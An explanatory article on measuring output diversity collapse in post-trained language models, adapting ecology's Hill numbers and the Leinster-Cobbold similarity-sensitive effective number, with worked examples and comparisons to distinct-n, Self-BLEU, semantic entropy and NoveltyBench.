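# Similarity-sensitive effective numbers as a measure of output diversity collapse in post-trained language models

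## Diversity collapse and the idea of an effective number

Output diversity collapse, also called mode collapse, is the narrowing of the range of responses that a language model gives to the same prompt. It appears during post-training, the later stages of training that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. It is easier to notice than to measure, because a model can word every response differently and still give much the same response each time. Ecologists have worked for decades on the related problem of measuring the variety of life in a forest or a lake. Many now use an effective number, which is the number of equally common, completely dissimilar species that would be as diverse as the community they are studying.

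### From base model to assistant

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A base model is trained only to do this, on a very large body of text. If someone types a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since both appear in its training text.

Post-training changes those probabilities. Methods vary, but Olmo 3, a family of models with open weights and open training data, follows a common order, which *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes in detail. The base model learned from about 6 trillion tokens. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still learns to predict text, but the text now consists of prompts paired with responses worth imitating. The version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering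 trained on about 2.3 million of these examples, with two other AI models as teachers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. The same version of Olmo 3 trained on about 200,000 such pairs. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses to about 105,000 prompts, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and training makes similar responses more likely. None of these stages, in its standard form, rewards a model for keeping several different good answers probable.

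To produce a response, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the response. Two runs on the same prompt can differ at any token. A response is therefore a random draw from a set of possible responses that is too large to list, some far more probable than others. Researchers can study this set by sampling from it. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses to each prompt from each of 13 Olmo 3 models. They used the same temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, for all 13 models so that differences in variety would come from the models themselves.

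### What collapses, and why it matters

Suppose a parent asks an assistant for a bedtime story on sixteen evenings, in a new conversation each time. In every story, a small fox gets lost in a wood, meets a wise owl or sometimes a badger, and reaches home before dark. The fox has a new name each night and no two stories share a full sentence, but the nearly identical plots are an example of output diversity collapse. Any one of the stories may be charming, and a parent who asked only once would have no complaint.

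The undated web page *Generative AI mode collapse* points out that post-training visibly improves the default response, while the loss of variety shows only across a large body of outputs. This may be part of why the problem persists. The signs of collapse it lists come from models that are now old, and include refusals to write unrhymed poems and an inability to produce random numbers.

Some narrowing is welcome. A model should give the same answer every time it is asked for seven times nine, so Karouzos and colleagues separate the removal of wrong answers from the narrowing that remains among right ones, which is the harmful kind. In creative work, it leaves many users with the same few plots and images. On contested questions, a model that has settled on one perspective gives it to everyone who asks, and researchers who use models to simulate a varied population get the same simulated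 person repeatedly. Narrowing also weakens several methods that improve answers through repeated sampling, either by taking a majority vote over many attempts or by relying on at least one attempt in a batch being right. If sixteen attempts all make the same mistake, these methods do no better than a single attempt.

### Species, abundance and the Hill numbers

Ecologists begin by sorting the organisms in a community into species and recording the relative abundance of each, which is its share of the whole population. The shares add up to 1, and absolute numbers are no longer used. The mathematician Tom Leinster (2011), in *Measuring Diversity*, notes that destroying nine-tenths of a forest might be terrible but would not lower its diversity if every species lived evenly throughout it. Similarly, the diversity of a model's responses depends on the share that each kind of response takes, and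 drawing more responses only improves the estimate of those shares.

Diversity depends on both richness, the number of species present, and evenness, how equally the individuals divide among them. Hurlbert (1971) wanted to restrict the term "species diversity" to at least these two components, but doubted that even this would keep the term useful. Richness alone is misleading. *What do we mean by diversity?* (Jost, 2019) gives the example of ten butterfly species, one abundant and nine vanishingly rare. In many ecological respects, this community is closer to one with a single species than to one with ten equally common species.

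How much, then, should a rare species count? The ecologist Mark Hill declined to choose. His *Diversity and Evenness* (1973) presents a continuum of measures, all of them estimates of the effective number of species, which differ only in how far they include or ignore the rarer ones. For a community with relative abundances $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, the Hill number of order $q$ is

$$D_q = \Bigl(\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i^{\,q}\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)}$$

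where $q$ can be anything from 0 to infinity. The formula looks arbitrary until one reads it as an average. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, treats $1/p_i$ as the rarity of a species, so that a species making up a tenth of the community has a rarity of 10. The Hill number is the average rarity of the individuals in the community, and $q$ settles which kind of average to take.

- At $q=0$ it is the ordinary mean. Each species contributes $p_i \times 1/p_i = 1$, so the total is the number of species present, which is richness. A species with one survivor counts as much as any other.
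- At $q=1$ the exponent has a zero in its denominator, but the formula approaches a limit, the geometric mean of the rarities. This equals the exponential of Shannon entropy, $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$, which measures how uncertain one is about the species of an individual drawn at random. Every species counts in proportion to its abundance.
- At $q=2$ it is the harmonic mean, $1/\sum p_i^2$. The sum is the chance that two individuals drawn at random belong to the same species, so the Hill number is how many pairs one would have to draw, on average, to get a matching pair.
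- As $q$ goes to infinity the formula approaches $1/\max p_i$, which depends on the commonest species and on nothing else.

Leinster illustrates the choice with two bird communities. The first has four species, one of which dominates, and the second has three species in balance. The counts that follow are invented for illustration.

| Birds of each species | $q=0$ | $q=1$ | $q=2$ | $q=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
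| 13, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.99 | 1.49 | 1.23 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The dominated community is more diverse at order 0 and less diverse at the other three orders, and both rankings are valid. Leinster recommends plotting $D_q$ against $q$ and looking at the whole curve, called the diversity profile, partly because someone who reports a single order might have picked the one that suits their conclusion. The shape of a profile can also be informative. For example, there are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of great apes are human, so the profile falls from 8 at order 0 to barely more than 1 almost immediately as $q$ increases.

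Hill numbers have long been used outside ecology. Political scientists use them to calculate the effective number of parties in a parliament, and *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies them to AI-generated images.

### Why an effective number is better than a raw index

The older practice is to report an index such as Shannon entropy or the Simpson index, $1-\sum p_i^2$, which is the chance that two individuals drawn at random belong to different species. Both rise as a community becomes more varied. But Jost (2006) argues in *Entropy and diversity* that an index of diversity is not itself a diversity, just as the radius of a sphere is an index of its volume but can't be used in place of it. Most people would agree that sixteen equally common species are twice as diverse as eight, yet the Shannon entropy rises only from 3 bits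 to 4.

The Simpson index can barely change even when most species disappear. The slides accompanying *Measuring diversity*, a 2012 paper by Leinster and the mathematical biologist Christina Cobbold, give an example adapted from Jost. A meteorite hits an island of 10,000 equally common species, wiping out 90% of them and leaving the rest untouched. The Simpson index goes from 0.9999 to 0.999, a fall of less than 0.1%. Shannon entropy goes from 9.21 to 6.91, a fall of 25%. The Hill number of every order goes from 10,000 to 1,000, a fall of 90%.

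The Simpson index changes so little near its maximum that a large loss of diversity is hard to see. Jost's solution is to convert any such index to the number $D$ of equally common species that would give the observed value. For the Simpson index, $D$ equally common species give $1-1/D$, so an observed value $x$ converts to $D = 1/(1-x)$. A value of 0.9999 converts to 10,000 species, and 0.999 converts to 1,000. The same method converts Shannon entropy to its exponential. Every index that depends on the relative abundances $p_i$ only through $\sum p_i^q$ converts to the Hill number of order $q$, so many apparently different diversity indices differ only in their units.

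If several equally large and equally diverse islands share no species, the diversity of the whole group is that of one island times the number of islands. Leinster calls this property the replication principle, and it makes percentages of an effective number trustworthy. Shannon entropy lacks it, as Leinster, again following Jost, shows with an oil company that plans to destroy all wildlife on 8 of 16 such islands, each with a diversity of 4. The effective number for the group falls by half, from 64 to 32. But the entropy falls only to $\log 32/\log 64$, or five-sixths, of its original value, so the company's lawyers can claim that 83% of the "diversity" will survive, and the environmentalists' lawyers can claim with equal right that the threatened islands hold 83% of it.

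A theorem also supports this preference. In *The Mathematics of Diversity*, Leinster (2026) lists desirable properties for a diversity measure based on abundances, including the replication principle, a value between 1 and the number of species, and the requirement that raising the diversity of one island never lowers the diversity of the whole group of islands. Only the Hill numbers have all the listed properties, so the argument for them depends on accepting every property.

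Not all ecologists are persuaded. Ricotta and Feoli (2024), in *Hill numbers everywhere*, call the non-linearity of the older indices a "supposed weakness". Jost, replying to an earlier critic, also notes that effective numbers should not simply be averaged. Suppose one wood has a single species and another has 100 equally common species, with none shared. At order 2 their diversities are 1 and 100, with a mean of 50.5, yet pooling them in equal parts gives a community with a diversity of only about 4. It makes no sense for the average part to be twelve times as diverse as the whole. Jost instead averages the underlying indices and then converts the result to an effective number, much as statisticians average variances before taking a square root. The two Simpson indices are 0 and 0.99, and their mean of 0.495 converts to a diversity of about 2. This is half the pooled figure, as it should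 be for two equally weighted woods with no species in common.

The raw indices are therefore still useful in the calculations. But the case for reporting an effective number as the final figure seems strong when people want to talk in ratios. Claims about diversity collapse are nearly always ratios, such as that a model has lost half or two-thirds of its variety.

### Six species of barnacle

The measures described so far treat any two species as completely different. Hill numbers leave out what *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* calls disparity, the degree to which the types in a collection differ. Leinster and Cobbold report in *Measuring diversity* that non-specialists are amazed to learn that six species of barnacle count as no less diverse than six wholly different animals if the abundances match. Jost makes a similar comparison between five species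 of rat and a set made up of a rat, an armadillo, a manatee, a pangolin and a monkey. Leinster proves that ignoring similarity can make a community look more diverse than it is, but never less.

Hill numbers ignore how similar species are to each other. Ecologists can accept this for some purposes, because even similar species are still separate species, but it makes Hill numbers almost useless for measuring the diversity of language model outputs. If each distinct response counts as a species, the parent's sixteen fox stories are sixteen species, each with a share of one-sixteenth. Their Hill number is 16 at every order, the highest value sixteen responses can reach. Sixteen stories with unrelated plots would also get 16, so a comparison of the model before and after post-training would find no collapse. Leinster and Cobbold addressed this by adding a table of how similar each species is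 to every other to the inputs of Hill's formula.

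## How the Leinster-Cobbold formula works

Leinster and Cobbold published their formula in the journal *Ecology* in 2012. Like Hill's formula, it gives an effective number of species and has an order $q$. Rare species get less weight as $q$ increases. A species counts for a lot in Hill's formula if few individuals belong to it, but in Leinster and Cobbold's formula only if few individuals belong to similar species as well. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* calls the result the Leinster-Cobbold number.

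### Abundances and similarities

The formula takes two inputs, the relative abundances $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, as before, and a similarity matrix $Z$, a table with one row and one column for each species. The entry $Z_{ij}$ is the similarity of species $i$ to species $j$, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), so every species has a similarity of 1 to itself.

The user decides how to define similarity. Leinster suggests the percentage genetic similarity of two species, the fraction of a list of traits on which they agree, or the proportion of evolutionary time before their lineages split. If nothing better is available, a crude taxonomic scale will do, such as 0.8 for two species of the same genus, 0.5 for species in different genera of the same family, and 0 for anything more distant. Distances $d$ between 0 and infinity can be converted to similarities with the formula $e^{-ud}$,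 where $u$ is a constant the user picks. Genetic similarities give a measure of genetic diversity, and trait similarities give a measure of functional diversity. For language models, the similarities have to come from comparing texts, and choosing how to compare them is a separate problem.

*Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) describes a hypothetical pond with two very similar species of frog and one species of newt. Suppose the two frog species have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.4 to the newt, and each species makes up a third of the animals.

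### From ordinariness to an effective number

The calculation starts by giving each species an ordinariness, which is its average similarity to an individual drawn at random from the whole community:

$$(Zp)_i = \sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j$$

The ordinariness of either frog is $\tfrac13(1 + 0.9 + 0.4) = 0.77$, and that of the newt is $\tfrac13(1 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 0.60$. Both figures are well above each species' one-third share. A species is always at least as ordinary as it is abundant, because its members resemble one another. A rare species can still be very ordinary if it resembles a common species or many other rare ones. Leinster gives the example of a region full of thorny bushes, where any one thorny bush seems ordinary even if its own species is scarce.

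The next step is to average ordinariness over all the individuals in the community. Two-thirds of the animals in the pond are frogs and one-third are newts, so the average is $\tfrac23 \times 0.77 + \tfrac13 \times 0.60 = 0.71$. A high average means that most of the population sits in a few similar species, so the last step is to take the reciprocal, $1/0.71 = 1.41$, which is higher for more diverse communities. The three species in the pond are about as diverse as 1.41 equally abundant species that are completely dissimilar.

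This calculation used the ordinary mean, and it gives the diversity of order 2. Other orders use other means. A power mean of order $t$ raises each value to the power $t$, averages the results and then takes the $t$-th root, so a larger $t$ gives more influence to the larger values. Leinster and Cobbold set $t = q-1$. Raising $q$ thus gives more influence to the most ordinary species, which raises the average ordinariness and lowers the diversity. Written out in full, the formula is

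$$D_q^Z = \Bigl(\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The outer exponent combines the root, $1/(q-1)$, with the reciprocal. The formula is undefined at $q=1$ and $q=\infty$, so the diversity at each is defined as the formula's limit.

| Order | Leinster-Cobbold number | Value for the pond |
|---|---|---|
| $q=0$ | $\sum p_i/(Zp)_i$ | 1.43 |
| $q=1$ | $\prod (Zp)_i^{-p_i}$ | 1.42 |
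| $q=2$ | $1/\sum_{i,j} p_i Z_{ij} p_j$ | 1.41 |
| $q=\infty$ | $1/\max (Zp)_i$ | 1.30 |

At order 0, the Hill number adds 1 for each species. The Leinster-Cobbold formula instead adds a fraction, $p_i/(Zp)_i$, which is close to 1 only if few individuals of other species resemble species $i$. Each frog adds 0.43 and the newt adds 0.56. *GAIT* (2019), an early use of the formula in machine learning, describes $1/(Zp)_i$ as the distinctiveness of an item, so the diversity of order 0 is the expected distinctiveness of a randomly drawn item. Unlike a species count, this diversity usually changes when the abundances change.

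At order infinity, the diversity value depends only on the most ordinary species. That species need not be abundant, as long as abundant species resemble it. A low value is therefore a sign of a dominant cluster, even if no single species in it is dominant.

The Hill numbers are the special case in which different species have a similarity of 0, so the matrix $Z$ is the identity matrix $I$. The ordinariness of each species then equals its abundance $p_i$, the sum becomes $\sum p_i \, p_i^{\,q-1} = \sum p_i^{\,q}$, and the formula reduces to Hill's. Leinster and Cobbold call this case the naive model.

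### Order 2 and Rao's quadratic entropy

The diversity of order 2 is one divided by $\sum_{i,j} p_i Z_{ij} p_j$, which is the average similarity of two individuals drawn at random with replacement. If the average similarity is 0.25, the diversity is 4.

In 1982 the statistician C. R. Rao studied the complementary quantity, the average *dis*similarity of a random pair:

$$Q = \sum_{i,j} p_i\,(1-Z_{ij})\,p_j = 1 - \frac{1}{D_2^Z}$$

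This is Rao's quadratic entropy, or Rao's $Q$. Geneticists use it to measure variation in DNA, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports it for responses from single language models and for pools of 750 responses from 15 models. With the naive matrix it becomes the Simpson index, and it shares that index's main fault, which is that a rise in $Q$ from 0.90 to 0.95 looks small even though it doubles the effective number from 10 to 20. Jost's conversion, $D_2^Z = 1/(1-Q)$, again corrects this. Rao's $Q$ and the diversity of order 2 always rank two collections in the same order, but they give different measures of how much more diverse one is than the other.

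Leinster and Cobbold add that anyone with enough data to calculate Rao's $Q$ can also calculate the diversity of every other order, and should do so. They also warn against using dissimilarities greater than 1, as some ecologists have, because these correspond to negative similarities and break the link to the Simpson index. The warning applies to text because cosine similarity, the usual score for comparing two texts, can be negative.

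### Properties that matter for text

Leinster and Cobbold prove that the measure is an effective number at every order, so a value of 18.2 means slightly more diversity than 18 equally common, wholly dissimilar species would have. They also prove that it satisfies the replication principle, but under a stricter condition than Hill numbers require. The islands must still have no species in common, and species on different islands must also have a similarity of 0.

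Two islands with one species each have a total diversity of 2 if the species are wholly dissimilar, but only 1.67 if their similarity is 0.2. Two equally common species with similarity $z$ have a diversity of $2/(1+z)$ at every order. Leinster points out that this rule also works in reverse. Someone unsure what similarity to give two species can instead decide how many species an equal mixture of them amounts to. If they decide on about 1.33, the similarity is 0.5.

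Merging two identical species leaves the diversity unchanged, and two nearly identical species have nearly the same effect as one. This is useful when species are reclassified, as in an example from the 2012 paper. Three wholly dissimilar species have relative abundances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. New genetic evidence then leads biologists to split the most common species into two, giving abundances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The animals are the same as before, but if the two new species count as wholly dissimilar, the diversity of order infinity doubles from $1/0.6 = 1.67$ to $1/0.3 = 3.33$. If they instead have a similarity of 0.9, which is more sensible for animals classed as one species until recently, each has an ordinariness of $0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.57$, and the diversity rises only to 1.75.

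Paraphrasing affects responses the way this reclassification affects species. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time, split evenly between two wordings. If we count distinct strings, the second wording is a new kind of response, and diversity at order infinity falsely doubles, as it did for the species. A matrix that gives the two wordings a similarity of 0.9 nearly removes the effect. A poor text comparison might give them only 0.6, which would remove less of it.

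Raising any of the similarities either lowers the diversity or leaves it unchanged. The diversity always lies between 1 and the number of species, and for given abundances it is highest with the naive matrix, which gives the Hill number. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* incorrectly states that the Hill number is always smaller than the similarity-sensitive diversity.

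Leinster and Cobbold accept that the choice of similarities is subjective, because they think diversity itself depends on which characteristics matter to the person measuring it. For example, any two strains of *Plasmodium*, the parasite that causes malaria, are nearly identical across the whole genome but can differ a good deal in the part that determines how the immune system recognises them. A researcher interested in immunity should compare strains on that part. Similarly, one community can have more genetic diversity than another but less functional diversity without contradiction. Using Hill numbers does not avoid the choice, since the naive matrix is itself an extreme assumption about similarity.

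Accounting for similarity seems right, but it makes the result depend on how similarity is defined. Two ecologists who count the same species in the same wood will get the same Hill number, but they may get different Leinster-Cobbold numbers if each chooses their own similarities. A reader who doesn't know which similarity matrix was used can't learn much from either Leinster-Cobbold number.

### Reading a diversity profile

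As $q$ increases, a diversity profile stays flat if all the species present are equally ordinary, and otherwise falls throughout. If one community's profile lies above another's everywhere, the first community is more diverse whatever weight rare species get. If the profiles cross, which community is more diverse depends on that weight, and the position of the crossing helps to explain how the communities differ.

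Leinster and Cobbold plotted profiles for a coral reef in the western Caribbean, using the naive matrix. Surveyors found three fewer species in 2005 than in 1996, so diversity fell at order 0. But the two profiles cross at about $q = 0.3$, and from order 1 upwards the reef was more diverse in 2005 by two or three effective species. The reef had lost some rare corals, while the abundances of the rest had become more even.

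Their butterfly example brings in similarity. Researchers counted butterflies of one subfamily, the Charaxinae, at two heights in a rainforest in Ecuador.

| Species | Canopy | Understorey |
|---|---|---|
| *Memphis arachne* | 89 | 23 |
| *Memphis xenocles* | 32 | 8 |
| *Memphis offa* | 21 | 3 |
| *Archaeoprepona demophon* | 14 | 37 |
| *Prepona laertes* | 15 | 0 |
| *Zaretis itys* | 25 | 11 |

With the naive matrix, the canopy is more diverse up to about order 5, and beyond that the two profiles are nearly identical. Leinster and Cobbold then gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5 and left all other pairs at 0. The values below are calculated from the counts.

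| | $q=0$ | $q=1$ | $q=2$ | $q=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy, naive | 6 | 4.67 | 3.68 | 2.20 |
| Understorey, naive | 5 | 3.79 | 3.21 | 2.22 |
| Canopy, with genus | 4.40 | 3.05 | 2.43 | 1.70 |
| Understorey, with genus | 3.35 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 2.22 |

When the similarity matrix accounts for genus, the profiles cross at about order 1, and the understorey is more diverse than the canopy at higher orders. This is because almost three-quarters of the canopy butterflies belong to the three *Memphis* species, compared with about two-fifths of those in the understorey. The naive matrix treats these three species as no more similar to each other than to any other species. Leinster and Cobbold admit that the similarity of 0.5 for species in the same genus is arbitrary, but argue that ignoring genus would discard relevant information.

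Leinster and Meckes prove that, for any symmetric similarity matrix, some mixture of the species has the highest diversity at every order, even though different orders can rank other communities differently. The profile of this mixture is flat. In the pond, it is about 48% newts and 26% of each frog, with a diversity of 1.46. Equal thirds would be less diverse because two-thirds of the pond would be frogs. Similarly, a language model that gave every possible wording the same probability would not have the highest possible diversity, because some ideas have many more wordings than others.

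### When one item resembles everything

Similarity can also produce effects that have no parallel among the Hill numbers. Suppose that a model answers a question with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and that the two answers have a similarity of 0. Its diversity is 2 at every order. Now suppose that one response in a thousand is a hedge with a similarity of 1 to both answers. The hedge has the maximum ordinariness of 1, so the diversity of order infinity falls from 2 to 1, while the diversity of order 2 falls only to 1.996. Leinster uses a matrix of this form to prove that the diversity of order infinity can jump when a rare species appears or disappears. Diversity of order 0 can also jump, but diversity of the orders in between cannot.

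Pooling can cause a similar problem. Miller (2026), in *Similarity-Sensitive Entropy under Representation Change and Inference*, studies the logarithm of the order-1 number, which corresponds to Shannon entropy. The ordinary Shannon entropy of two pooled collections is never lower than the average of their separate entropies. With similarities, it can be lower, even with only three items. For example, the model that splits evenly between "yes" and "no" has a diversity of 2, and a model that always hedges has a diversity of 1. Averaging their entropies and converting back to a diversity gives 1.41, but an equal pool of their responses has a diversity of only 1.15. *GAIT* conjectured that two further conditions on the matrix would prevent this, but Miller disproves the conjecture with an 18-item counterexample.

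A vague response may well resemble several specific ones that do not resemble each other, although a good measure of text similarity would not treat a hedge as identical to two opposite answers. This is a reason to be careful with order infinity, and with comparisons between a pool of models and the individual models in it.

### Doing without a list of species

In the ecological examples above, somebody had already sorted the organisms into species, but nobody has done this for a language model's responses. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), which extends a rival effective number based on the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, lists two weaknesses that limit Hill numbers outside ecology: they require knowing how common each species is, and they ignore similarity between species.

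Leinster and Cobbold faced the same difficulty with microbes. Biologists can measure the similarity of two samples of bacteria well, but often have no settled list of species to assign them to. Diversity can be estimated without such a list. For order 2, one draws pairs of individuals at random, records the similarity of each pair, and divides 1 by the mean similarity. For order 3, one draws three individuals at a time and multiplies the similarity of the first and second by that of the first and third. For any whole number $q \geq 2$, one draws $q$ individuals and multiplies together the similarities between the first and each of the others. If $\mu_q$ is the average of this product over many draws, the diversity is $\mu_q^{1/(1-q)}$.

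Leinster and Cobbold also compared the gut bacteria of a lean child and an overweight mother directly from DNA sequences. With the naive matrix, the two profiles cross at about order 1, so neither person's bacteria are clearly more diverse. With genetic similarities, the child's are more diverse at every order. The effective numbers also fall sharply, to between 1.2 and 1.3 for both people, because the sequences are all so similar, so the comparison depends on differences in the second decimal place.

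For a sample of $n$ responses from a language model, the simplest approach is to treat each response as its own item with a weight of $1/n$. The ordinariness of response $i$ is then the mean of row $i$ of the matrix, $s_i = \frac1n \sum_j Z_{ij}$, and the formula becomes

$$D_q^Z = \Bigl(\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n s_i^{\,q-1}\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Miller proposes this estimator for order 1, where it equals the exponential of the average of $-\ln s_i$. Its accuracy as an estimate of the model's true value depends on the sample size. If two responses are identical strings, they can count either as two items of weight $1/n$ or as one of weight $2/n$, because merging identical items never changes the result.

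Sorting responses into groups is a special case of the formula. If every entry of $Z$ is 1 for responses in the same group and 0 for responses in different groups, the formula treats all the responses in a group as identical, and the result is the Hill number of the groups. Miller proves this for order 1, and the rule about merging identical items extends it to all other orders.

### Ten responses from two models

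Suppose two models each respond to the same prompt ten times, and each produces ten distinct strings. Model A's responses cover five themes, with two responses on each. Eight of Model B's responses share a single theme, and the other two each have a theme of their own. Responses on the same theme have a similarity of 0.9, and responses on different themes have a similarity of 0.2. Because each string occurs only once, the Hill number of the strings is 10 for both models at every order.

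Every response from Model A is in the same position. It has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.9 to its partner and 0.2 to each of the other eight, so its ordinariness is

$$\tfrac{1}{10}(1 + 0.9 + 8 \times 0.2) = 0.35$$

Since all ten responses are equally ordinary, the profile is flat, and Model A scores $1/0.35 = 2.86$ at every order.

Model B has two levels of ordinariness. For each of the eight responses on the common theme, it is

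$$\tfrac{1}{10}(1 + 7 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 0.2) = 0.77$$

and for each of the two lone responses it is

$$\tfrac{1}{10}(1 + 9 \times 0.2) = 0.28$$

The common theme has a total weight of 0.8 and the lone responses have a total weight of 0.2, which gives

$$D_0 = \frac{0.8}{0.77} + \frac{0.2}{0.28} = 1.04 + 0.71 = 1.75$$

$$D_1 = 0.77^{-0.8} \times 0.28^{-0.2} = 1.59$$

$$D_2 = \frac{1}{0.8 \times 0.77 + 0.2 \times 0.28} = \frac{1}{0.672} = 1.49$$

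$$D_\infty = \frac{1}{0.77} = 1.30$$

The table sets these results beside the Hill numbers of the strings and those of the themes.

| | $q=0$ | $q=1$ | $q=2$ | $q=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, strings as species | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Model A, themes as species | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Model B, themes as species | 3 | 1.89 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| Model A, with similarity | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
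| Model B, with similarity | 1.75 | 1.59 | 1.49 | 1.30 |

Model A's score of 2.86 is below its theme count of five because the similarity of 0.2 between themes makes every response somewhat ordinary. Even ten responses on ten different themes would score only $10/2.8 = 3.57$.

If Model B were Model A after post-training, the loss of diversity would be 39% at order 0, 48% at order 2 and 55% at order infinity. These percentages also depend on the similarities. For the same responses, the loss at order 2 would be 69% if different themes had a similarity of 0 instead of 0.2.

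The order matters here because the two lone responses, a fifth of Model B's output, supply about two-fifths of its diversity at order 0 and none at order infinity. If further training moved all ten responses to the common theme, Model B would score 1.10 at every order, but its count of distinct strings would still be 10.

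## Counting distinct outputs and counting distinct meanings

Counting distinct strings gives both models a score of 10 because changing even one comma makes a new string. Two older methods address this without a table of similarities. One counts distinct words and short phrases instead of whole responses. The other sorts responses into meaning classes, which are groups of responses that say the same thing, and counts the classes.

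### Counting words and phrases

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams, so a set with no repeated n-grams scores 1. Researchers usually credit the measure to Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), who in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* tried to stop chatbots from answering "I don't know" to almost everything.

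Counts of this kind detect stock phrases well. For *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) had six models summarise 500 news articles, and found the phrase "The article also notes that" 41 times in StableLM's summaries. They also found that most such scores depend heavily on text length. Longer texts repeat more words, so distinct-n falls with length even if nothing else about the writing changes.

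*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) offers a correction. It divides the number of different words, $N$, by the number one would expect from drawing the same total number of words, $C$, at random from a vocabulary of $V$ words:

$$\frac{N}{V\Bigl[1-\bigl(\frac{V-1}{V}\bigr)^{C}\Bigr]}$$

Suppose a program picks words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000. Its distinct-1 score is about 0.95 for a 100-word text and 0.63 for a 1,000-word text, although the program is the same. The adjusted score is about 1 for both. On several collections of real conversations, the original score fell almost linearly as the samples got longer, while the adjusted score stayed steady.

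Self-BLEU, introduced in *Texygen* (2018), adapts BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures how many n-grams a translation shares with reference translations. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) explains that Self-BLEU takes the BLEU score of each text against all the others and averages the results, so a low value means high diversity. Self-BLEU depends less on length, but for long texts it can be too low to be informative. All six models in the news experiment scored between 0 and 0.05, though summaries of different articles would be expected to share few phrases anyway.

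Paraphrase defeats all of these measures, adjusted or not. Suppose two models each answer the question "Which city should I visit?" three times.

| Model | Answers | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | I would visit Rome. / Try the Italian capital. / Perhaps Italy's largest city. | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D | I would visit Rome. / I would visit Oslo. / I would visit Lima. | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Model C gets the highest possible score even though it recommends only one city, while Model D recommends three and gets about half that score. Self-BLEU also wrongly ranks Model C as more diverse, because Model D's answers share the words "I would visit". A model's wording can therefore become more varied even as its answers become less varied in meaning.

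Word counts are still common. In *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025) examined 188 papers that measure diversity. Distinct-n and similar ratios appear in 43 of them, and averages of pairwise distance, including Self-BLEU, appear in 52. They found no measure that, like the Leinster-Cobbold number, combines how common the categories are with how much they differ.

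### Sorting answers by meaning

Meaning classes entered this field through a different problem, estimating how uncertain a language model is about the answer to a question. Several conflicting answers probably indicate uncertainty, but several wordings of one answer may not. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate this with the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1, the Shannon entropy of the three strings is 0.94, but the entropy of the two meanings is only 0.33. As effective numbers, these are 2.57 strings and 1.38 meanings.

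Kuhn and colleagues call the entropy of the meanings semantic entropy. They put two answers in the same class if each implies the other, a test called mutual entailment. They include the question with each answer because "Paris" implies nothing by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it implies "The capital of France is Paris". A small language model trained to recognise entailment applies the test, and it agreed with manual labels 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

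A year later, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) published a fuller version in *Nature*, under the title *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It includes a simpler variant that needs only the answers, not their probabilities. This variant sorts about ten sampled answers into classes by meaning and takes the Shannon entropy of the class shares. The exponential of this entropy is the Hill number of order 1, with meanings as species.

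Across 30 combinations of model and task, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for an entropy based on exact wording, so grouping by meaning removes variation irrelevant to whether the model knows the answer.

Mutual entailment can also be too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method counted two meanings. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives another example, in which two accurate descriptions of heating ice fail the test because they present the information in a different order.

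These problems get worse as responses get longer. Two versions of the parent's fox story do not imply each other, because the fox has a different name and says different things in each. Mutual entailment would put all sixteen stories in separate classes, so the count would be no better than counting distinct strings.

### A looser test for open-ended responses

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) replaces entailment with a test of usefulness. Two responses count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Stories with the same plot and different names are equivalent under this rule, so the fox stories would mostly fall into one class.

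None of the existing text-similarity scores they tried, including BLEU, matched human judgement well on this question. They therefore labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by hand, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 79% in one place and 71% in another. Either way, it misjudges at least a fifth of pairs, a high error rate for a measure that relies on it for every comparison.

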